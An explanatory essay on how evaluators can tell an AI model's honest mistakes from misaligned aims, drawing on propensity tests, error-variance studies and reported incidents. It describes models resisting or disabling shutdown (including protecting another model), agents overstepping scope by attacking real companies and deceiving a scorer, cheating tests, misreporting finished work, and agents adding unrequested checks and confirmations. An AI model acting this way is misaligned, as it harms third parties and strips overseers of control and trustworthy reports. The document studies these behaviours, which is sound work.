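- At θ = 1, on the upper limit, *P* = 1.136 × 0.996 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57.
- At θ = 2, well outside, *P* = 1.136 × 1.000 × 0.062 ≈ 0.07.

A success rate of 7% on this question doesn't prove that a model has a strong bias. On the ability curve, again with *a* = 1, a model whose ability is about 2.6 below the difficulty also succeeds 7% of the time. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs questions with different intervals. Suppose a second question is equally difficult but has an interval from 1 to 3:

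| Model | Success with interval −1 to 1 | Success with interval 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ample ability, tendency of 0 | 100% | 7% |
| Ample ability, tendency of 2 | 7% | 100% |
| Ability 2.6 below the difficulty of both | 7% | 7% |

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also made their questions deliberately easy, so that models would rarely fail for lack of ability. In one illustration, a model that may prefer red or blue has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Any model worth testing can tell which number is larger, so a wrong choice is much more likely to come from the preference.

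Their tests had about 250 such questions for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. Each question had three options, one of which was a poor choice for a model biased in either direction. A model guessing at random would be right about a third of the time, so a rate as low as 7% would suggest that something was systematically steering it towards wrong answers.

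To check the method, the researchers instructed twelve models to show each tendency at seven levels, from −3 to +3, and then estimated the levels from the models' answers. For most combinations of model and tendency, the estimates correlated with the instructed levels at 0.9 or higher. For introversion, however, the correlation was 0.60 for GPT-4o and only 0.12 for one other model.

One result shows how ability can still affect measurements of tendency when the questions are easy. Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side of the ultracrepidarianism scale even when the prompt told it to be overconfident. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues leave open whether it was unable to follow the prompt or resisted it. Its estimates on the scale still rose with the instructed level (correlation 0.95), so it was probably not ignoring or completely misunderstanding the prompts. But it may have been unable to imitate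 strong overconfidence. An evaluator could test this by asking the same model to predict how an overconfident person would answer each question. If it predicted well, inability would be a less plausible explanation.

The method also treats a tendency as a single number and fixes in advance how much random variation to expect. On the question with the interval from −1 to 1, a success rate of 57% implies a tendency of 1 or −1. A model with a tendency of 0 that makes careless errors 43% of the time would have the same rate. Varied questions help here too, because careless errors should be equally common whatever the interval, but a model whose careless errors all fall on one side would still look biased.

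### Do tendencies improve predictions?

If the estimates capture something real, information about tendencies should help predict results on other tests. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One classifier's inputs showed only which abilities each question required, while the other's also showed which tendencies would help or hurt. They compared the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

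They began with 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so that a habit of answering regardless would be costly. For models with a neutral prompt, adding the four tendencies raised the average AUROC from 0.673 to 0.693. They then used six existing benchmarks that nobody had designed around a tendency, including questions from the SAT and LSAT admission tests:

| What the classifier had to predict | Average gain in AUROC | p-value | Models with a gain |
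|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from benchmarks it had trained on | +0.0015 | 0.38 | 8 of 12 |
| A benchmark it had never seen | +0.0190 | 0.0068 | 10 of 12 |

The gain on unseen benchmarks is small but unlikely to be chance, and predicting results on a new kind of task is usually what evaluators want. There was no reliable gain on familiar benchmarks, perhaps because the first classifier had already learned their peculiarities from the abilities they required. The information about tendencies may have captured some difficulty that the list of abilities had missed, so the improvement is evidence that the additional labels are useful, but not that they measure something wholly separate from ability.

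Romero, Li and colleagues extended the method to 28 tendencies in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026). The tendencies come mainly from research on people and include risk aversion, neuroticism and altruism. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice could use such a list, since the code asks them to watch for changes in propensities. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended interval on a scale from −3 to +3. GPT-5.1 then used written rubrics to judge each question's interval without seeing the intended one.

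The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both limits were within one level of the intended ones for 83.2%. On average, the levels that the two intervals shared made up 80% of all the levels that either covered. The 83.2% is more impressive than the 80%. Because the intended intervals were wide, an annotator who answered "−3 to +3" every time would have scored 71% on the overlap measure. The same annotator would have been within one level at both ends for only a third of the questions.

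Romero and colleagues say this is a check of internal consistency. Nobody has independently established the right interval for each question. The battery is a set of instruments for later experiments, and the researchers didn't use it to estimate any model's tendencies.

The list raises the error problem again because it includes both conscientiousness, which the researchers classify as a personality trait, and security, which they classify as a value. A model could leave out a scan because it is careless or because it cares little about security. An evaluator who found the coding model low in conscientiousness but normal in its concern for security would have some reason to call its omissions slips. But the evaluator would need questions that can separate the two tendencies, and the researchers say that interactions between tendencies still need study.

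### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another approach starts with the errors themselves. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They use a formula from statistics:

*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the target. Variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

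The formula can separate the two explanations that fitted the coding model's original log. Give the model 1 for running the scan and 0 for omitting it, so that the target is always 1, and repeat each of the 100 tasks many times:

| Behaviour | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of omitting the scan on every task | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Always omits it on ten tasks, never on the other 90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

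Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 results per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly more incoherent errors than the shorter ones, although their accuracy was about the same. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, because a model that happens to get confused may both reason for longer and give an unusual answer. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning,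 incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, and seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

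Averaging several answers also made errors more coherent. With o4-mini, variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. A developer could have several copies of the coding model vote on whether a change needs a scan. This would remove most random omissions but not consistent ones.

Ability affects this measure as well. For a single pass-or-fail task in which a model succeeds with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence is *p*. A model that passes 90% of the time therefore looks more incoherent than one that passes half the time, because it is better at the task. Hägele and colleagues use this kind of formula for their software tasks. Their comparison of longer and shorter attempts largely avoids the problem because both groups scored about the same, but a comparison between a weak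 model and a strong one would not.

### Is a consistent error an aim?

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with systematic misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. Because variance accounts for a growing share of error, they infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a misaligned goal. This inference depends heavily on the association between bias and misalignment, but consistent errors also have other causes.

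On the science and general-knowledge questions, the target is the correct answer. A model that has learned a false fact about chemistry will give the same wrong answer every time. Its error is all bias, even though it is aiming only at the right answer. Smith, who never carries, is another example, because her errors have no variance.

Inconsistent errors can also come from an aim. A model that wants a low score on a multiple-choice test could pick a different wrong option each time, which would make it look confused. All four combinations are possible:

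| | Same wrong result each time | Different wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Inability or ignorance | The model has learned a false fact | The model doesn't know and guesses |
| An aim | The model always skips the scan when it thinks a change is minor | The model picks wrong answers at random to lower its score |

Whether a tendency looks consistent also depends on what the evaluator measures. GPT-5.6 Sol used different methods to cheat on METR's tasks, but each was a way to pass the tests. An evaluator comparing the methods would find variance, while one comparing the results might find a consistent pattern.

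The researchers further divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. This does not separate ignorance from a wrong aim, since a model can miss its training objective for either reason. The division also shows a limit on their forecast. They believe the training objectives for the tasks they studied were close to what the developers wanted. Where developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect the second kind of bias to dominate as models become more capable. Their results are therefore weak evidence about models that learned to cheat because cheating earned rewards.

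The method is also least complete for open-ended questions about AI safety, where values matter most. Measuring bias requires a target, and these questions have no agreed right answer, so Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much a model's answers differed from one another. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time. This is evidence against its having a fixed view on the matter, at least in that setting, but some of the variation may have been in how it expressed itself.

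Evaluators can combine this design with the others to test whether a consistent error comes from inability. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, they can supply the relevant textbook page and ask again. If the error disappears, it was probably due to ignorance. If it remains, they can ask neutrally what the page says, as in the tests of honesty, to find out whether the model understood it.

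Suppose an evaluator does this for the coding model's three unexplained omissions, running each task 50 times. In one task, the model omits the scan 48 times, although it can find the files, can operate the scanner and says in separate conversations that the scan is compulsory. The error-incoherence is only 0.04, and neither inability nor ignorance seems to be responsible. The model may have a settled policy of skipping the scan in such tasks, or it may be as reliably forgetful as Smith. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that further runs cannot rule out forgetfulness without an assumption about how forgetful such models are. In the other two tasks, the model omits the scan only five times in 50. Those omissions look more like slips, but a model with a weak preference for security would also skip the scan occasionally.

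## In which cases does the verdict stay ambiguous?

Real failures often come with evidence that the coding model's log lacks, such as the reasoning a model wrote before it acted or the results of a follow-up experiment. This evidence rules out some explanations, but in several well-documented cases it doesn't settle whether the model made a mistake or acted on something it values.

### Misread instructions

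In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. A drive for self-preservation could explain this. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested another explanation, that the model's instructions conflicted. The user had asked for answers to the problems, but the shutdown would come before the model could submit them.

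The researchers built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight to the step that triggered the shutdown.

| What the model was dealing with | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| A shutdown message in the middle of the task, with no earlier warning | 7% |
| The same, after a warning that such a message might come and that the model must comply | 84% |
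| The same, with a statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with the news that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped | 100% |
| The original instructions, but with the shutdown after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

The first figure overstates the problem because the strict count also treats a run as failed if the model only tried to submit early or save its work. The clarified instructions also worked for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

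The case for error is that Gemini got the priority of its instructions wrong. Whenever it failed to comply after the warning, it had written that it needed to complete its task or at least keep its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Sometimes it did nothing at all, because it treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Google DeepMind describes the danger as accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

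The main evidence for reading the behaviour as a value is the 16% of runs that failed even though the warning had told the model to comply. A commenter on the post argued that Gemini may have recognised that avoiding shutdown was useful for its task, but given explicit instructions more weight. Clearer instructions would then outweigh the tendency without removing it, and it could return wherever those instructions were missing. Someone replied that wanting to finish this particular task explains all the results, without assuming a general drive to keep running. The first commenter answered that the same reasoning would apply to many other tasks.

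The result of the run with the later shutdown is good evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake. But we would also expect that result from a model that cares too much about finishing its work. The experiment is therefore better at distinguishing confusion from self-preservation than from excessive attachment to the task.

An evaluator could check for misreading by showing the instructions to other copies of the model and asking which has priority. If they nearly always name the shutdown, misreading is a poor explanation. The evaluator could also test a harmless version of the conflict. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) suggests telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If models waver just as much over desserts, wavering over a shutdown is weak evidence that they are trying to survive.

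Later results weaken misreading as a general explanation. Palisade told models that allowing shutdown should take priority over any other instruction. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter wording mostly reduced resistance but did not end it, and Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. Google DeepMind found Palisade's clarifications less effective than its own, so the exact wording matters.

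The position of an instruction can also affect whether a model follows it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. This makes it more plausible that the coding model follows a reminder but not a standing rule because of where each appears.

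### False beliefs about the situation

When someone acts on a false belief, it helps to ask whether the action would have been acceptable if the belief had been true. A person who leaves a restaurant with a stranger's coat, thinking it is their own, has made a mistake. But if they steal a coat they think belongs to a rich man, and it actually belongs to a poor one, the false belief doesn't excuse the theft.

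Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that entered the systems of three real organisations during what should have been a simulated exercise. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this had happened. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment. If the models had been right that they were offline, they would have attacked only fictional targets, as the exercise required.

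The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and never reconsidered.
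- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That fairly describes most of what happened. But Anthropic also says that the runs that continued did so because the model thought the real system was part of the challenge, and it mentions that reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs. It is hard to blame ignorance when a model keeps attacking a system it knows is real and has no reason to think the owner has agreed.

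Mythos 5 is the harder case because its false belief may have come from its aim, just as people who badly want to finish something are good at finding reasons to think they are allowed to. An evaluator could give fresh copies of the model the same evidence, without an exercise to complete, and ask whether the systems are real. If fresh copies recognise real systems much more often than copies doing the exercise, the task is probably distorting the model's judgement. If both make the mistake equally often, ignorance is a better explanation. Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, so the newest model's better behaviour is only weak evidence of progress.

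The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also involved a false belief, but one that excuses much less. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had a test task that was impossible to complete in the intended way. They wrongly believed that OpenAI was using an automated scorer that would read the record of their work and fail them if they had obtained the answer illegitimately, so they looked for information that would help them deceive it.

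If such a scorer had existed, breaking into another company's systems to learn about it would still have been wrong. The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that the attack was an intended part of the task. The false belief explains why the agents wanted information about the scorer, but not why they were willing to attack a company to get it.

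Another explanation is that the agents took messages from other agents as instructions. OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. In a sample of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 25 appeared to be acting at least partly on an assignment from another agent. An evaluator could test this explanation in a sealed environment by sending agents the same request from a sender with authority and from one without. If agents comply only with the first, they are probably misjudging who may give them orders. In the same sample, 97 agents showed interest in the scorer, which suggests that most had a reason of their own to join.

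These counts are rough. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader suggested that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. Both descriptions can be true, because a system that tries so hard to pass a test that it gives little weight to other people's property has shown something about what it values, at least in that setting.

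### Unreliable restraint

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which, Reuters reported, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. That description fits a defect of ability, such as losing track of permissions during a long task or being unable to tell which actions they cover. It also fits a defect of commitment, where a model knows the limits but crosses them when it has enough to gain.

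The direction of the errors would provide some evidence. Suppose testers give a model 400 tasks that each call for a step near the edge of its permissions, half just inside and half just outside. If the model oversteps 20 times and needlessly holds back 20 times, it seems to judge the edge poorly. If it oversteps 40 times and never needlessly holds back, it seems to give the limit too little weight, although it may just interpret its permissions generously.

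The testers could then make the forbidden step more useful without rewording the permissions. Skill at reading permissions shouldn't depend on how much the model would gain by ignoring them. If the model's rate of overstepping rises from 10% to 40%, and separate copies of the model still describe the limits correctly, a lack of commitment to the limits becomes the more plausible explanation.

Ability and commitment are hard to separate completely because reliable people take precautions. Someone who cares about catching a train and knows that they oversleep will set an alarm. A model could similarly look up its permissions before each risky step. If testers provide a quick way to do this and the model never uses it, forgetfulness no longer fully excuses its errors. But the model may not realise that it is forgetful, and then it has no reason to take precautions.

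An agent that oversteps its limits is dangerous whether it loses track of them or disregards them, but the fix may differ. Software that displays the relevant permission at each step should help a model that loses track, while a model that disregards its limits may need barriers it can't cross.

### Failing to notice

Suppose the coding model edits a settings file that contains a customer's password and submits it without comment. When someone later asks about the file, the model immediately finds the password and explains why it shouldn't be there. Since it had the ability and the knowledge, the obvious explanation is a lapse of attention, though what people notice depends partly on what they care about. A host who fails to notice that a guest has nowhere to sit may be absent-minded, but if it happens at every party, the guests will reasonably wonder how much the host cares about them.

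The verdict stays ambiguous in an experiment that Summerfield and colleagues criticise. Researchers told a model, playing an assistant at a car company, to write positive comments about the company's research. They then announced an audit and asked the model to report any unethical requests. It didn't mention the comments, and the researchers called this spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues object that the model may never have regarded the request as unethical. That explanation is simpler than deception, but it leaves open whether the model was bad at recognising an ethical problem or gave such problems little weight.

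The Hugging Face records show a similar silence on a much larger scale. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which did so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. The search may have missed some cases, but the agents were certainly capable of considerate behaviour, since some of them apologised to the others for setting off false alarms. This selective attention to others counts against general absent-mindedness.

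To test for selective attention, an evaluator could put two problems in the same file, such as an exposed password and a typo that stops the program from running. The evaluator would first check that the model finds both equally easily when asked. If it then mentions the typo unprompted in 90% of runs and the password in only 30%, general inattention can't explain the difference. But the model might have learned to look for typos because its training rewarded working programs.

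Another test would raise the stakes without pointing to the password, for instance by mentioning that the company is about to publish the code. A model that cares about security should then look more carefully. If it doesn't, it may not care, or it may not have realised what publication implies. The evaluator could check the second explanation by asking separate copies of the model what publication implies. Failure to notice a harm is evidence of indifference only if concern would have made this model notice it, which is much harder to establish for a model than for a person.

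### Negligence, habit, weakness of will and chance

We have words for failures that seem to fall between an honest mistake and a deliberate choice. If any of these words describes a real third category, evaluators cannot infer a value just by ruling out inability and ignorance.

Negligence is a failure to take care that one could and should have taken. Anthropic comes close to this verdict on Mythos 5 when it says that, whatever the model believed, the lengths it went to "fall short of ideal behavior". A careful agent would have stopped to check. But other people set the standard of care, and a model can fall below it because it gives the possible victims little weight or because it is bad at recognising when it needs to check. A finding of negligence can therefore help assign responsibility, but it doesn't establish what the model values.

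Habit is a better candidate for a third category. A habit is a response that a situation triggers whether or not the response still serves a purpose. Psychologists test for habits in rats by training them to press a lever for food and then making the food unappealing. A rat that keeps pressing is acting out of habit. An evaluator could run a similar test on the coding model by telling it that another system has already scanned a change and that a second scan would achieve nothing. If the model scans anyway, habit is a good explanation, although the model may also be treating the other system as unreliable. A model that scans out of habit may also skip the scan automatically when a task looks unfamiliar, and the omission would not be evidence for or against a concern for security.

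Weakness of will means acting against one's own judgement about what is best. Some of the Hugging Face agents seem to fit this description, because they questioned whether the attack was ethical and then took part. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Strictly speaking, this isn't weakness of will, because the agent recognised a rule, decided that other considerations outweighed it, and concluded that it should continue.

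The agents could also act on ethical objections when they took them seriously. One asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. A different agent decided not to join the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, ethical concerns only rarely limited the agents' actions. Still, these exceptions make it harder to claim that the agents judged correctly but were unable to restrain themselves.

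A clearer test for weakness of will would offer the model a way to bind itself. People who want to give up smoking and doubt their resolve may ask a friend to hide their cigarettes. Similarly, an evaluator could offer the model, before an exercise, a setting that blocks access to every system outside the exercise's scope. A model that chooses the block, but goes out of scope when the block isn't available, looks more like someone with a weak will than a model that refuses the block does. The result would be less informative if the model chose the block only because it recognised a test. The model's written reasoning might not show whether it did, because, as Summerfield and colleagues point out, researchers disagree about how well such reasoning reflects what leads a model to act.

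Random variation is the simplest possible explanation for a model's lapses. Summerfield and colleagues argue that perfect behaviour is a poor null hypothesis (the result to expect if nothing interesting is going on), because randomness in a model's outputs will produce some lapses without any ill intent. One of their examples is a study of models cheating at chess, which counted unexpected moves as cheating, though these may just have been bad moves. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for o3's attempts to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.

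If the coding model has a 3% chance of skipping a scan, there may be no further reason why it skipped one on Tuesday and not on Monday. That omission is neither a mistaken judgement nor a choice. Chance explains the timing of the omissions, but the evaluator still has to explain why the rate is 3% and not 0.1%. The cause could be a habit, a limit on attention or a weak preference for security.

### Everyday coding work

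Most failures are far less dramatic. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on real projects. It defines misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to extract possible episodes and then check its own results, which left 16,118. In 90.5% of these, the agent made extra work for the developer or lost some of their trust, but did not damage the system.

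This definition covers an agent that misunderstands a request, one that writes faulty code and one that disregards a rule. Tang and colleagues deliberately leave values out of their analysis because chat logs cannot provide reliable evidence of them. They do assign causes, but most of their categories fit both readings:

| Cause in the study | Share of episodes | As a mistake | As a difference in priorities |
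|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% | The agent lost track of the instruction | The agent gave it little weight |
| Impossible to determine | 26.9% | The log doesn't show | The log doesn't show |
| Unclear or incomplete instruction | 15.4% | The agent guessed wrong | The agent chose the interpretation that suited its own aims |
| Earlier context lost | 4.3% | The agent forgot a decision | The agent treated the decision as unimportant |
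| Default behaviour overrode an instruction | 2.4% | The agent acted out of habit | The agent preferred its own standards |

The largest category contains episodes in which an agent failed to follow a clear instruction and the researchers could find no more specific reason. Together with cases whose cause could not be determined, it accounts for more than half of all episodes. The labels are also uncertain, since two human experts chose the same causes for only 65% of a sample, and GPT-5.4 matched their agreed answers 72% of the time.

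In some episodes, agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or added checks to scripts that developers wanted to keep short. These look like habits from training. In 22.6% of episodes, agents misreported their own work, usually by claiming something was finished or working when it wasn't. An agent might do this because it hasn't checked, or because its training rewarded reports of success. Asking it a neutral question, as in the MASK benchmark, could show whether it knew the report was false.

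Breakdowns became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but violations of developers' explicit rules made up a growing share of them. These figures don't establish that better models make fewer mistakes and that the remaining breakdowns show their priorities, because the share of violations can grow while the number of violations falls. If faulty code drops from ten cases per 1,000 messages to four, and rule violations drop from ten to eight, the violations' share of the two rises from 50% to 67%. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more effectively than obedience to developers' rules, since correct code is easier to measure. That could leave an agent bad at following such rules or inclined to disregard them.

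Replaying the sessions would provide better evidence. From the point just before a violation, an evaluator could let 50 copies of the agent continue the task and ask another 50 to list the developer's current rules. If many of the lists omit the broken rule, forgetting is a likely cause. If nearly every list includes it and most of the copies that continue the task still break it, the agent either gives the rule little weight or has a habit that overrides it. Reversing the rule would help identify a habit. If the agent asks for confirmation both when the developer requires it and when the developer forbids it, the agent isn't responding to the developer's wishes.

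### Seeing too much or too little

Researchers who look for bad aims may find them too easily. Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute compare studies of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", observers treated it as evidence of real linguistic ability. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

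Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in much of the research on scheming: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and language that presupposes intentions. Researchers often give a model a goal, close off the acceptable ways to achieve it, and then attribute the resulting behaviour to the model's own aims. The model may only be playing a role, as an actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone.

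The comparison with acting is helpful but limited, as the 2026 incidents show. Anthropic's models were playing attackers in a fictional exercise, and they broke into real companies. A decent actor who discovers that the gun on stage is loaded will stop the scene. The research model likewise stopped, while Opus 4.7 carried on. A system's response to learning that the consequences are real is therefore better evidence of its priorities than how well it plays the part.

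Some of the criticisms also don't apply to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody wrote a scenario to tempt the agents into it, and their instructions told them to use only the intended method. The impossible tasks did push them towards cheating, but OpenAI had set those tasks unintentionally. Summerfield and colleagues, writing a year earlier, did not claim that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future models. Their demand for control conditions is still as reasonable, and the shutdown experiments show how much such conditions can reveal.

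Evaluators also risk the opposite error, excusing a real tendency one incident at a time. An ambiguous instruction may explain the first failure, a false belief the second, an impossible task the third and an odd prompt the fourth. If each innocent explanation has a 70% chance of being right, and the four are independent, the chance that all four are right is about 24%. Developers also have an interest in finding innocent explanations for what their own models do.

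An excuse for a model's behavior may also work in one setting and fail in another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once it removed language that stressed the importance of the model's goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz told Fortune that they had used no such language in their study of whether models would protect one another. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of positive interactions. Pressure to reach a goal can't fully explain this result, although the history the researchers supplied may have suggested a role for the model to play.

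Evaluators can guard against both errors by deciding in advance which result would make them give up their explanation. If unclear priorities cause a model to resist shutdown, the resistance should disappear when the priorities are made clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance did disappear under Google DeepMind's wording, but Grok 4's increased under Palisade's. Anyone who still blames ambiguity for Grok 4's resistance has to explain what is unclear about an instruction to put shutdown above everything else.
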